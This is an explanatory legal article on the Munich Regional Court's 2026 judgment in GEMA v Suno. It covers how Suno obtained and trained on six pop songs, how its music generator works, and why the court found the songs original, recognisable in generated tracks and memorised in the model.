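# GEMA v Suno: training on and storing protected songs as copyright infringement

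## What did GEMA and Suno dispute, and what did the court decide?

In *GEMA v Suno*, the Regional Court Munich I (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) held on 31 July 2026 that Suno had infringed copyright in six well-known pop songs. Suno is a US company whose music generator turns a few lines of text into a finished recording with singing and instruments. The claimant, GEMA, is the German society that collects licence fees for composers, lyricists and music publishers. The court found infringement in Suno's copying of the songs in the United States to train its software, in their storage inside the trained software on German servers, and in Suno's offering them to users in Germany.

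The court's 42nd Civil Chamber ("the chamber") decided the case, and the Bavarian state has published its judgment, LG München I (2026), in German with numbered paragraphs. German courts summarise each side's arguments before giving their own reasons. Here, the arguments fill paragraphs 30 to 105, and the reasons begin at paragraph 111. Statements in paragraphs 30 to 105 are therefore claims by GEMA or Suno, and the chamber often rejected them.

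### The parties and the songs

GEMA is a collecting society. Authors and publishers transfer rights in their music to it, and it licenses that music to users and distributes the income. According to its statement on the ruling, *Court rules in favour of music creators*, GEMA has more than 100,000 members in Germany and also represents over two million rightsholders worldwide. It wants AI companies to take licences as well. In the German broadcaster DW's report *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026), GEMA's chief executive Tobias Holzmüller says he wants Suno to negotiate and does not want to put it out of business.

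Suno released a first test version of its song generator in July 2023. The lawsuit concerns versions 3.5 and 4. A user types in lyrics or describes a song, picks a style and a title, and within seconds receives two recordings to play, download or publish. A free account allows ten songs a day for non-commercial use. Subscribers pay $10 a month for 500 songs or $30 for 2,000, and may use the results commercially. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany* reports that Suno has more than two million paying subscribers, is on course for revenue of $300 million a year, and was valued at $5.4 billion in June 2026.

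The best known of the six songs in Germany is probably "Atemlos durch die Nacht" ("Breathless through the night"), a Schlager (catchy, sentimental German pop) that Kristina Bach wrote and Helene Fischer made famous. "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin" are disco songs by Boney M., and "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" are by the synth-pop band Alphaville. The sixth is Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5 (A Little Bit of ...)", which borrows from an older mambo by Pérez Prado. GEMA therefore limited its claim to the chorus, which Bega and a co-writer had composed themselves, and the chamber treated that chorus as a work in its own right. According to DW, GEMA also demonstrated the generator with Modern Talking's "Cheri Cheri Lady", but the chamber did not rule on that song.

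A pop track usually involves several separate rights: copyright in the composition (the melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement), copyright in the lyrics, and rights in the particular recording, which typically belong to a record company. GEMA sued only over the compositions. It told the court that its claims did not extend to the lyrics, and it asserted no rights in any recording. It submitted recordings only so that the judges could hear the music.

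GEMA's staff and lawyers produced the tracks it brought to court by typing the original lyrics into Suno's generator, together with the title and a general style such as "Schlager" or "Latino Pop". The words in the tracks were not evidence against Suno, because GEMA had supplied them. The prompts contained no instructions on melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement, so the parties argued about where the matching music had come from.

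GEMA also had to show that it held the rights it was suing on. It relied on supplementary agreements, signed between September 2024 and October 2025, in which authors, publishers and representatives of deceased authors gave it the exclusive right to use the songs in AI systems, expressly including training and output. Suno challenged these agreements on many grounds, including that some signatories had signed slightly different versions and that the late composer's daughter and former manager had signed for "Daddy Cool" under a power of attorney. The chamber accepted the agreements, although one of the three co-authors of the two Alphaville songs had not signed one. German law allows each co-author to seek an injunction (a court order to stop) against an infringer without the others, so GEMA could seek one for those songs on the authority of the two who had signed. It claimed damages only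 for the other four songs.

### From the warning letter to the judgment

GEMA's lawyers sent Suno a warning letter on 17 January 2025. In German copyright practice, such a letter identifies the alleged infringement and gives the other side a chance to stop before a lawsuit. GEMA's letter listed the songs and linked to the generated tracks. GEMA filed its claim on 21 January. It says that by then Suno had not answered repeated requests to take a licence.

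GEMA added its challenge to the training on 21 October 2025, nine months into the case and without Suno's consent. The chamber allowed the extension because it would avoid a second lawsuit and because both parts of the case depended on the same questions about how the model works and who holds the rights. The extension required the Munich court to apply US copyright law, because Suno had trained its model in the United States.

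In November 2025, while the Suno case was pending, the same chamber ruled largely in GEMA's favour in a lawsuit against OpenAI over German song lyrics in ChatGPT. OpenAI has appealed. The Suno case extended GEMA's litigation from lyrics to playable music, the licensing of which GEMA regards as its core business.

At the hearing on 9 March 2026, the court played all the original songs and the generated tracks, and the judges questioned a witness about who had composed "Daddy Cool". CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), an entry in a law firm's case tracker, gives 7 April as the deadline for Suno's remaining written submissions. The court gave judgment on 31 July.

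### Exclusive rights, exceptions and the two directives

Copyright gives authors exclusive rights, which means that nobody else may do certain things with a work without permission unless the law makes an exception. Two of these rights are central to this case. The reproduction right covers making copies. The right of communication to the public covers bringing a work to an audience without handing over a physical copy, such as by broadcasting it or putting it online. This second right includes a narrower one, making available, which applies when people can access the work from a place and at a time they choose, as on a streaming service.

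An altered version of a song still needs permission if the composer's creative choices remain recognisable in it. Copying even a short passage can infringe if the passage expresses the composer's own creativity.

Exceptions limit these rights for particular purposes. In Germany, Suno invoked the text-and-data-mining exception, which permits copying works to analyse them automatically, for instance to find patterns and correlations. Rightsholders can opt out by reserving their rights, and for works online the reservation must be machine-readable. US law has a more open-ended defence, fair use, under which a court weighs four statutory factors case by case. In both systems, a judge first asks whether the defendant did something that the author's exclusive rights cover, and considers exceptions only if the answer is yes.

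The German rules must conform to two EU directives. The InfoSoc Directive of 2001 harmonised the reproduction right (Article 2 of the directive, section 16 of the German Copyright Act) and the right of communication to the public (Article 3, section 15 of the Act). The Digital Single Market (DSM) Directive of 2019 introduced the general text-and-data-mining exception in Article 4, which Germany adopted as section 44b. German judges must interpret their national provisions in light of these directives, so when the chamber decided what counts as a copy, it was interpreting a concept that applies throughout the EU.

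However, its interpretation does not bind courts elsewhere. The Regional Court heard the case at first instance, so a higher court can review its ruling. The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg has the final say on what the directives mean. Suno asked the Regional Court to pause the case and refer questions to the EU court. A first-instance court may do so but does not have to, and the Regional Court declined because it considered the EU court's existing case law on copying and communication to the public sufficient. On the day of the judgment, Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it disagreed with the ruling and was considering an appeal.

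### Four acts under two laws

An AI model like Suno's consists largely of parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. Suno trained its model in the United States, adjusting these numbers step by step using millions of complete recordings. It also kept the finished model on servers in Germany to give users there quick responses. Under EU rules on cross-border disputes, the applicable law is that of the country for which the claimant seeks protection, so the chamber applied US law to Suno's acts in the United States and German law to those in Germany.

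| Act | Place | Governing law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training copies: copying recordings of the songs to prepare training data and train the model | United States | US law | Infringing (reproduction); no fair use |
| Copy in the model: storing the songs in the model's parameters | Germany | German law | Infringing (reproduction); text-and-data-mining exception does not apply |
| Offering the model and the music generator to users | Germany | German law | Infringing (communication to the public); the narrower making-available claim failed |
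| Altered versions of the songs in the generated tracks | Germany | German law | Infringing (reproduction and communication to the public); here too the making-available claim failed |

LG München I dismissed GEMA's claim under the making-available right. GEMA had relied primarily on that right for the last two acts, and only in the alternative on communication to the public in general. For one song it had entered the same prompt 176 times, and it submitted a single resulting track for each of the six songs. The chamber held that this did not prove that users could call up the songs whenever they chose. GEMA won on the broader right instead. CMS wrongly reports that the generated tracks were found to infringe the making-available right.

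The chamber held, under US law and on the facts before it, that Suno's training copies were unlawful. It accepted that training a music generator can in general be fair use, but denied Suno the defence chiefly because its generator had produced tracks substantially similar to the songs. The headline that AI training infringes copyright therefore oversimplifies the decision. GEMA comes close to that claim when it says the court confirmed that AI providers must obtain licences from GEMA, even under US law.

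The chamber made no finding against the training copies under German law. GEMA had directed its training claim only at acts in the United States. The chamber did find that the songs were fixed in the model's parameters on German servers, and it held that these copies infringed copyright under German law. It said that copies made to prepare training data fall in principle within the text-and-data-mining exception, but added in paragraph 289 that such copies were not at issue in the case. The chamber left open whether songs stored in a model's parameters are also copies under US law, a question GEMA had not raised.

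The difference would matter to a developer that trains a model in Germany on songs to which it has lawful access and whose owners have not reserved their rights, if the model retains none of the songs. That developer would not be liable under either the US holding on training copies or the German holding on the copy in the model. Both holdings depend heavily on what Suno's generator produced. Martin Senftleben, a professor of intellectual property law in Amsterdam, told DW that the lawsuit was new because GEMA used generated tracks to connect training on songs with harm to the market for them.

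### Suno's defences

Suno did not dispute that the six songs were in its training data, or that its generator had produced the tracks GEMA submitted. It argued that the songs lacked the originality that copyright requires and that listeners could not recognise their protected elements in the tracks. It said the model contained statistical patterns, not songs, and that numbers nobody can play back are not legally a copy. Even if they were, it argued, the text-and-data-mining exception covered them. It also denied that a Munich court had jurisdiction over training in the United States, and maintained that the training was fair use in any event. Finally, it said that responsibility for any resemblance lay with whoever had entered the complete lyrics and tried repeatedly, in this case GEMA.

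## How did Suno obtain the songs and train on them?

GEMA and Suno agreed on most of what happened to the six songs between YouTube and a listener in Germany. LG München I sets out most of these technical facts in paragraphs 9 to 25, then reports the contested claims in a German verb form that marks them as claims. Readers can easily miss that signal in an English machine translation, Munich Regional Court I (2026). Paragraph 32 of the translation reads as if the court had found that the songs "are fully and unchanged memorized in the model", but the German verb shows that GEMA was alleging it.

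The example here is "Forever Young", because the judgment includes screenshots of the prompt that GEMA's side entered for it. The facts below apply equally to the other five songs.

### Ripping the stream

Anyone can play "Forever Young" on YouTube for free, but saving a copy is harder because YouTube uses two web addresses for every audio or video file. Users see the address of the page where the song plays, but not the address where YouTube stores the file itself. YouTube generates this hidden address with a complex algorithm, called a "rolling cipher" because it changes frequently. A program that has worked out the hidden address once may fail after the next change.

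Suno got past the cipher by stream-ripping, which means saving a permanent copy of something a platform offers only for streaming. The undisputed facts do not include which program it used. Such tools generally find the hidden address much as a browser does to play the song, and then keep the data. Marcus Schmahl, writing for the music-technology site Gearnews, reports that the presiding judge called the stream-ripping undisputed when she announced the ruling. Suno objected on legal grounds, arguing that the cipher restricts copying but not access, since anyone may listen. The chamber nevertheless counted the circumvention against Suno under both German and US law.

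Suno told the court that it had taken the recordings exclusively from YouTube, at some time between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024. GEMA replied that Suno had to prove where each recording came from, including whether it had also used physical sources. The dates, for which Suno is the only source, mattered because the two sides disagreed about whether YouTube carried a valid reservation of rights when Suno copied the songs. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* describes the background, including "notices placed on YouTube", as largely undisputed, but Suno denied that there had been any such notices.

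### Bundles and working copies

Suno collected metadata, such as titles, genres and lyrics, from websites that offered it freely, and joined it to the ripped audio in what the judgment calls "bundles". The bundle for "Forever Young" would have held the recording, its title, its lyrics and a label such as "synth-pop". The model needed this text to learn which words go with which sounds. When a user later types a title, genre or lyrics into a prompt, the model generates music from the patterns it learned in connection with them.

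To prepare the material for training, Suno converted and reformatted the files, extracted features from them and produced spectrograms, which are images showing how strong each frequency is at each moment. It then created training, validation and test datasets. Developers generally use training data to adjust a model, validation data to check its progress during training, and test data to measure the result on material the model has not trained on. Suno also saved backups of the training data.

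One ripped recording became several copies, and the chamber later treated the download, the converted versions and the backups as copies under US law. Suno pointed out that its files were copies of copies, since it had made them from other file formats, but the chamber considered this irrelevant.

### Turning sound into tokens

A neural network calculates with numbers, so Suno converted the bundles into tokens, small units that consist only of numbers. For audio, the first step is to cut the signal into slices about 10 to 50 milliseconds long, depending on the method and the quality required. The chamber gives the tempo of "Forever Young" as 68 beats per minute, so one beat lasts almost nine tenths of a second and spans about 18 to 88 slices. A four-minute song would have 4,800 to 24,000 slices.

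An audio token encodes properties of its slice. The judgment's examples are loudness, timbre (the colour of a sound, which distinguishes a trumpet from a violin), the spread of energy across frequencies, brightness, and whether the software detected a voice. The software quantises these properties, which means it deliberately discards detail by rounding them to a limited set of values. Two slices that differ only slightly can therefore end up with the same token.

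Suno argued that, because of this loss, nobody could reconstruct any section of the original recording exactly from such an abstraction. The chamber agreed that a perfect match was hard to imagine, but added that quantisation drops details that human senses barely register. A tune extends over many slices and can remain recognisable even if each slice is rounded a little.

Suno then turned the tokens into vectors, which are lists of numbers that work like coordinates, with related tokens lying close together. These vectors contained information about meaning, order and structure, which Suno used in training.

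### Adjusting the parameters

Before training, Suno's model was a set of parameters with random values and could not produce a song. Suno used the vectors to adjust those values gradually over many training cycles and billions of calculations.

The part of the generator that works with tokens is usually trained to predict the next token in a sequence. The model receives the beginning of the sequence and calculates how probable each possible next token is. The training software compares this with the token that actually comes next in the recording and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable next time. Over millions of recordings, the parameters come to reflect general regularities, such as which chords tend to follow one another in a Schlager.

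Suno needed complete recordings because a fragment does not show how a song develops over several minutes or how a genre's conventions are followed across verses and choruses. Suno therefore processed the whole of "Forever Young".

Training produces a set of parameters. Both sides accepted that these parameters do not contain the original songs as audio files, but they disagreed about whether the parameters contain the songs in another form. The chamber concluded that they do contain the six songs in another form.

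### Where chance comes in

Suno's generator contains two kinds of neural network, which the chamber together calls "the model". One is a generative pretrained transformer, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It builds a sequence by repeatedly calculating which token is likely to come next.

The last layer of the transformer has one neuron, or calculating unit, for every token that could follow. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, and a higher activation means a more likely token. A function called softmax then converts the activations into probabilities that add up to 100%. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each activation and divides each result by the total. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that only three tokens could follow a given note:

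| Candidate token | Activation | *e* to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 67% |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |

The judgment calls the network deterministic because it will produce these same three percentages every time it has the same parameters, internal state and input. Any randomness comes in the next step, when the software chooses a token. If it always takes the most probable token, it will choose A every time and the result will remain predictable. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, it will choose A about two times in three, B about one time in four and C about one time in eleven. The chosen token then becomes part of the input for the next calculation, so choosing B even once can change the rest of the melody.

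The effect of random selection adds up quickly over a song. If the choice in the table came up ten times in a row, the software would draw A all ten times in about 2% of attempts. If A had a probability of 99%, it would do so in about 90% of attempts. Random selection can therefore produce much more variety where the parameters leave several continuations open than where they strongly favour one.

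Both sides told the court that Suno's system involves selection of this sort. GEMA described randomising mechanisms that alter the model's results after it produces them. Suno described a selection based on probability, which it said was meant to produce creative variety and not to replicate anything. For "Forever Young", GEMA's side entered the same prompt twelve times. Repeating a prompt in separate runs does not steer the model, because the input and the parameters stay the same. In principle, the probabilities also stay the same, and only the random draws differ.

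The second network is a diffusion model, which removes noise from sound. Developers add artificial noise to recordings and train the model on them until it can distinguish the noise from the music. In use, the model estimates how much of the signal is noise, subtracts part of that estimate, and repeats the process on the slightly cleaner version until it no longer detects a relevant amount of noise. The estimate is also deterministic, so the same noisy input gives the same result. However, diffusion systems commonly start from randomly generated noise, so chance can still affect the output.

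The undisputed facts do not include how Suno divides the work between the two networks. In one common arrangement, a transformer generates a sequence of tokens and a diffusion model turns it into audio.

### Delivery to listeners in Germany

Suno stored its model in Germany on edge servers, which are powerful machines located close to the people who use them. The servers belong to an outside provider that operates such servers worldwide.

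GEMA's side gave the style as "80s, Synth pop, male voices" in its prompt for "Forever Young". Users can also upload a sample recording, refer to other music as inspiration, exclude styles or choose the singer's gender. Each prompt produces two recordings, so the twelve prompts for this song would have yielded 24 recordings, and GEMA submitted one of them.

A user can start listening to a track while the generator is still producing it, and during that time an edge server holds the unfinished recording. Suno stores the finished version on other servers, and playing it creates a temporary copy in the memory of the user's device. If the user publishes the track on Suno's music service, other people can play it there. Otherwise, they need the direct link.

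Some further details come only from Suno. It said that the edge servers automatically delete the unfinished recordings after a few minutes, and that the servers for finished tracks are in the United States. GEMA disputed that the copies were merely temporary. The chamber did not decide this question because the copies had economic value for Suno either way. On 7 April 2026, after the hearing, Suno also told the court that it no longer kept any of the model's parameters on servers in Germany. The chamber disregarded this as a new factual claim made too late.

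According to the undisputed facts, more than 10 million people in total had used Suno by May 2024, and it had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024 alone. GEMA said Suno had over one million paying subscribers. At the prices in the July 2026 judgment, a subscriber who uses the full monthly allowance pays 2 cents a song on the $10 plan and 1.5 cents on the $30 plan.

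## Were the songs protected, and do the generated tracks reproduce them?

Suno argued that the songs were not original enough for copyright, which would have ended the case if correct. It also argued that nothing original in the songs was recognisable in the generated tracks. If correct, this would have defeated the claim over the tracks and removed GEMA's main evidence that the songs were in the model.

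### What counts as original in a pop song

Originality is a concept of EU law, so the same test applies to a song, a photograph or a chair in every member state. The author must have made free creative choices that reflect their personality, and copyright covers only the elements that express those choices. In *Mio*, a furniture case from December 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that a work made entirely of familiar features can be original if their arrangement reflects the author's creative choices. A work inspired by an earlier one can also be original.

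Pop composers share much of their material. To separate this from what is protected, LG München I followed *Goldrapper* (2015), a judgment of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. A composer's creativity can lie in the melody, rhythm, tempo, harmony, arrangement or handling of the instruments. Work that merely applies the textbook rules of music is not protected, and very simple note sequences and familiar rhythms remain free for everyone to use.

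The chamber acknowledged that "Daddy Cool", for instance, has a well-known chord sequence, but found the song original because of other choices, chiefly a musical question and answer between verse and chorus. The verse phrases start just after the first beat of the bar, and the chorus phrases start exactly on it.

Suno also named other songs that it considered similar. For "Atemlos durch die Nacht", these ranged from "My Polly" (1899) to a 2018 song by Noah Cyrus. The chamber replied that these songs approached the highest note much less dramatically. For "Forever Young", Suno pointed to Pachelbel's Canon and Cat Stevens's "Wild World". The chamber accepted that the verses of "Wild World" also move downwards but, with little explanation, saw no similarity relevant to copyright in either piece.

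### Two songs built on older music

Of the six songs, "Rasputin" was the most open to challenge because its verse resembles an older Turkish folk song, "Kâtibim". In the first half of the verse, the chamber found similar stretches of melody but a different rhythm and phrase structure. It also listed details that the folk song lacks, including a dotted figure on the first beat, a short ornament in the third and seventh bars, and a falling close in the fifth. But the second half of the verse and one riff in the introduction clearly resemble the folk song.

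The composers added a chorus, which the folk song does not have. It moves from B minor to B major, and from a folk style to harmony associated with the blues. The chamber held that joining the two verse sections to this new chorus was creative and made the song as a whole original. It also pointed to the almost minute-long instrumental introduction and the balalaika, both unusual in disco.

Under this reasoning, others are still free to use "Kâtibim" itself. The reasoning also meant that GEMA needed a match that included the chorus of "Rasputin", because the second half of the verse is so close to the folk song that a generated track matching only that passage would have proved little.

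The chorus of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5" loops a riff by Pérez Prado, with saxophones playing it in octaves. The riff lasts about five seconds at the start of a 1949 recording. Suno's own expert had written that such octave basses are standard in Cuban piano music and that the rhythm comes from generic mambo accompaniments. The chamber used this against Suno, reasoning that if the riff was generic, Bega and his co-writer had taken nothing creative from Prado, and their chorus was a separate work.

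That left the new vocal part, which consists mainly of one two-bar motif and two variants over a bass that alternates between two notes. The chamber regarded this simplicity as a deliberate choice. The singer works through a long list, and the melody keeps returning to the same step between C and B flat while the chord beneath it changes, which creates calculated relationships from very little material. Of the six findings, this one best shows how low the threshold for originality is.

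Suno's expert also saw a little creativity in that melody. The expert accepted original elements in five of the six songs, which undercut Suno's claim that none qualified. The judgment mentions no such concession for "Rasputin". For "Atemlos", the expert accepted the hook of the chorus, with its striking downward leap of a sixth, and eight bars in the second part of the chorus. For "Big in Japan", the expert accepted the sung melody and two instrumental passages.

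The concessions were less useful to GEMA for the other two songs. In "Daddy Cool", the expert accepted the string parts as original but rated the creativity of the singing as very low. In "Forever Young", the expert accepted the synthesiser introduction and the synthetic trumpet melody at the end. The generated tracks are generally closer to the originals in the singing than in the instruments, and the generated version of "Forever Young" has no closing trumpet solo. Suno could therefore accept that the instrumental passages were original and still deny copying them.

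### How different is different enough?

Under section 23 of the German Copyright Act, an altered version of a work needs the author's consent unless it keeps a sufficient distance from the original, meaning that the original's creative elements are no longer recognisable. For music, the test is whether an average listener would recognise them. Bega's chorus was sufficiently distant from Prado's mambo because it had borrowed only a generic riff. The chamber then applied the same test to Suno's tracks.

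In *Mio*, the EU Court also held that infringement does not depend on the overall impression of the two works. A track can therefore infringe despite new instruments, a different tempo or missing sections. The chamber found at least one protected element recognisable in each of the six tracks. It did not need to decide whether the tracks were adaptations or copies, since under German law a recorded adaptation is also a copy.

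The comparison is most precise for "Forever Young". Its melody is built on a descending sequence of thirds (a third is the distance from, say, G down to E). The chamber followed this sequence bar by bar:

| Bars | Original | Generated track |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 7, verse melody | G to E, F to D, E to C | The same, apart from one added note in bar 4 |
| End of the verse melody | Falls from C to A, avoiding the expected close on G | The same |
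| 6 and parallel bars, chord | D minor | D major, slightly blurred |
| 8 and 16, chords | A minor, then G major | G major from the start of the bar |
| 20, melody | Skips the expected F and introduces a high A | The same |
| 26 to 28, chorus melody | G, E, C | The same |
| 31, chorus melody | Falls from C to A | Stays on C |

The verse ending is the strongest of these matches. The composers left the melody unresolved on A instead of closing on G, the obvious choice. The chamber calls this a "melodic question mark", and the generated track ends its verse the same way. The track also reproduces the pauses that break up the chorus and make it sound halting and plaintive.

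The chamber asked how much a listener would notice each difference. It considered the altered chords barely noticeable because the melody above them is identical. In bar 31, both the original A and the generated C belong to the F major chord underneath, so the change hardly stands out.

Other differences are easier to hear. The generated track doubles the beat, which makes it less like a ballad, and its introduction is twice as long. A synthetic trumpet plays for about 20 seconds after the first chorus. Suno argued that this trumpet varied the melody of the chorus, but the chamber replied that the trumpet and the singing never overlap. These changes affect the arrangement but not the tune.

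### Close copies and looser ones

The tracks for three other songs are nearly as close. The generated verse of "Big in Japan" matches the original melody note for note and differs only slightly, in its rhythmic phrasing. The track also contains the descending figure F, E, D on which the chorus is built, but it lacks the original's groove figures, and its synthesiser riffs are much cruder.

The generated track for "Atemlos" has the same key, tempo and four sections as the original, and its chorus melody is almost identical. Its chorus also ends on G sharp minor, where a Schlager would normally resolve to a major chord. The clearest difference is that the original melody leaps up an octave to introduce the chorus, while the generated melody comes to rest just before it.

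For "Mambo No. 5", the generated melody sometimes has a C flat where Bega's has a C. The chamber thought this merely sounded like slightly flat singing. The track does not contain the Prado samples, but those were not part of GEMA's claim.

"Daddy Cool" is a looser match, and the chamber worded its finding more cautiously. For the other five songs, it said the tracks had taken so much of the melody and composition that the originals were undoubtedly recognisable. For "Daddy Cool", it said only that the original elements were recognisable here too. The generated verse keeps the rhythm and the question-and-answer pattern but changes some of the notes. The bass riff is simpler, a C minor chord becomes B flat major and later C major, and a keyboard replaces the funk guitar. The strings do not match the original, although the chamber found they play a similar role.

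Some of the chamber's reasons for "Daddy Cool" are quite abstract. A dialogue between verse and chorus, or between a low voice and a choir, is close to a general musical idea, which other composers should be free to use. The finding is more convincing when the chamber ties the pattern to particular notes and rhythms, as it does for the chorus, where it found only minimal changes to the melody.

"Rasputin" is open to a similar objection, even though the chamber put it among the clear cases. The protected combination depends on the new chorus, where the generated melody departs noticeably from the original. The original descends from B through A, G sharp, F sharp and E to D sharp. The generated melody also descends, but it only partly matches the original and moves to D major instead of B major. It fits beneath the original like a second, lower voice.

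The chamber nevertheless found the chorus recognisable because of the identical rhythm, the repeated notes at the start and the shift to a brighter chord that does not occur in the verse. Rhythm is weaker evidence than melody here because the prompts contained the original lyrics, and the number and stress of the syllables influence where notes fall in a bar. The chamber accepted that lyrics influence a song's rhythm but held that they do not dictate it.

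GEMA says it chose the six tracks because each was the most striking result for its song. The comparison therefore indicates how close the generator could come to an original, but not how close it usually came. This does not weaken the finding that these six tracks reproduced the songs.

### Why the judges did not appoint an expert

Suno asked the court to appoint an independent expert on originality and on recognisability. The chamber refused both requests. The judges had heard all the recordings in court and had reports from experts hired by each side.

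The legal tests made the refusal possible. Courts judge originality in music from the viewpoint of people who are reasonably familiar with musical questions and open to them, and recognisability from that of an average listener. The judges counted themselves in both groups, so they believed they could answer both questions without help.

The headnote of *Goldrapper* describes judges assessing originality by listening to the music and obtaining an expert report. The chamber read that case as requiring a court expert only exceptionally, for example to assess an extremely short sequence of notes. GEMA's claim covered five whole songs and a complete chorus. The distinction is reasonable, particularly since Suno's own expert had accepted original elements in five of the six.

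The refusal is easier to question on recognisability. Besides listening, the chamber worked through scores, chord functions and individual notes, which an average listener would not do. An expert report submitted by GEMA supplied the fullest transcription and the score excerpts printed in the judgment. The chamber said Suno's transcription differed only in places, but a neutral expert could have settled those differences.

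The lyrics also make the comparison harder, because anyone who hears a voice singing the words of "Forever Young" is likely to recognise the song, whatever the tune. GEMA's claim covered only the music, so the judges had to disregard the words, the most obvious similarity between the recordings. They did not discuss this problem in their reasons on recognisability. The scores are a safeguard because they allow the notes to be compared without the words. For "Forever Young", "Big in Japan" and "Atemlos", so much of the notation matches that an expert would probably not have changed the result. An independent opinion could have made more difference for "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin".

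Suno also complained that GEMA had argued recognisability in detail only on 3 March 2026, six days before the hearing. The chamber gave Suno time to respond after the hearing and held that the late submission had not delayed the case.

The chamber also applied its musical findings to the US part of the lawsuit. It held that US law requires no more creativity than EU law, so it did not assess the songs' originality again. It also equated recognisability with the US test of substantial similarity, under which a court first compares the protected elements and then asks how an ordinary listener would respond. According to the chamber, US courts do without an expert when considering the listener's response. It does not say the same about comparing the protected elements, which is more technical.

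Early commentary has described the chamber's method without criticising the refusal. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* portrays the judges as doing their own musicological analysis. Simmons & Simmons expect expert evidence to be critical to how AI developers present such cases. The only musical experts in the Munich case were hired by the parties, and Suno's had conceded much of the argument on originality.

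## How did the court conclude that the songs were in the model?

In paragraphs 242 to 261, LG München I inferred from the generated tracks that the six songs were in the model's parameters. It relied on the tracks because researchers cannot yet identify which parameters of a model like Suno's hold a particular melody. Suno did not dispute that it had trained the model on the songs. GEMA's side entered prompts that contained no music, and the generator produced recognisable versions of the songs. The tracks were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

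### From the tracks to the parameters

Under the chamber's definition, a model has memorised a training item if its parameters contain at least part of the item's content, and not only patterns and correlations drawn from it. The retained content need not be complete or exact.

Suno argued for a stricter approach that distinguished regurgitation, the output of an exact copy, from "memorisation effects", outputs that merely resemble a training item. It argued that GEMA had shown no regurgitation and that memorisation effects proved nothing about the parameters. GEMA replied that researchers do not use the term "memorisation effects". The chamber did not require an exact copy, since audio tokens discard detail from the start. It noted that researchers adapt their standards to the medium. For images they accept a very small difference between pixels, and for music they combine automatic similarity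 scores with human listening.

Suno's objection still has some merit. Researchers who study language models usually look for word-for-word copies, because a model would not reproduce fifty consecutive words of a text from a general knowledge of English alone. The looser the match, the easier it is to explain by general patterns. A model trained on thousands of disco songs might well write something that resembles one of them.

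The chamber's inference that the songs were in the model is strongest where a generated track departs from convention in the same way as the original. The generated "Forever Young" leaves its verse unresolved, and the generated "Atemlos" ends its chorus on a minor chord. A track that followed the general rules of pop and Schlager would have done neither. The inference is weaker for "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin", where the tracks follow the originals less closely, but the chamber treated all six songs alike.

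Researchers had shown years earlier that generative models can retain training items. *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (Carlini, 2025) describes the first large demonstration, which used the language model GPT-2. The team checked 1,800 candidate passages by hand and found that 600 were memorised training text. In later work, the image generator Stable Diffusion was given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz" and produced a near-copy of a photograph of her from its training data. According to Carlini, the only possible explanation is that the model had stored the picture.

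Suno had submitted this essay to the court itself. The essay mainly warns lawyers about relying on published papers. Carlini and his co-authors were looking for leaks of private data such as phone numbers, not for creative works. They designed prompts to bring out the worst case and counted only what they could prove, so their figures are neither averages nor totals. The essay advises lawyers to collect their own evidence. GEMA had done so by testing Suno's generator with the songs in dispute, so the warning weakens its case less than it would a claim based only on published papers.

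To rule out chance, the chamber cited an essay by the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues quote its central point in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025): if a model can reproduce memorised content, that content must be encoded in its parameters, because it could not be anywhere else. This argument works only if the prompt did not already contain the content.

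### What GEMA's side typed in

For each song, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the same combination of lyrics, title and style repeatedly:

| Song | Style entered | Identical prompts | Recordings, at two per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager | 176 | 352 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, Disco, Electronic, Soul, Funk | 14 | 28 |
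| "Forever Young" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5" | Latino Pop | 4 | 8 |
| Total | | 338 | 676 |

Of these 676 recordings, GEMA submitted six.

Suno told the court that GEMA had deliberately provoked the results with thousands of complex prompts over months, including instructions on structure. The chamber called this "simply false". Suno's exhibits included an analysis that listed 3,779 GEMA prompts, but only 338 concerned the six songs. The chamber disregarded the other 3,441 as irrelevant. They might have helped to show how common memorisation is in Suno's model, but the claim was only about these six songs.

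The chamber described the 338 prompts as simple and open-ended. That is correct for the music, because the prompts specified only its style. If GEMA had uploaded "Forever Young" as a sample recording, a matching melody would have shown only that the software could copy its input.

However, the prompts identified each song very specifically. Suno had trained its model on recordings bundled with details such as title, genre and lyrics, and GEMA entered all three. Researchers deliberately use the same technique. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), an audit of another music generator, reused the exact inputs that had accompanied a track in training because they were the most likely to bring out memorised material.

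GEMA's test was therefore a good way to find out whether the songs were in the model, but not how often an ordinary user would receive one. GEMA said that users regularly enter original lyrics, which Suno denied, but this dispute has no bearing on what the parameters contain. Suno's terms of use prohibit entering entire song lyrics, which the chamber considered irrelevant to memorisation for the same reason.

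### Could the lyrics have produced the tunes?

Suno's main alternative explanation was that complete lyrics leave the model few options. It argued that the number of syllables, their stress and the punctuation dictate the rhythm and the contour of the melody, and that general musical patterns learned in training supply the rest. Under this explanation, the model could produce a similar song even if the original were not in its parameters.

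The chamber accepted that words have some influence on a melody. A stressed syllable usually falls on a strong beat, and the number of syllables affects how long the notes are. But a text does not determine which notes a singer sings, how far the melody leaps, which chords accompany it or how fast it goes. Schubert and Carl Loewe, for instance, wrote different melodies for Goethe's poem "Erlkönig". The chamber also did not think the styles narrowed the choice much, since labels such as "Schlager" or "Funk" fit many tunes.

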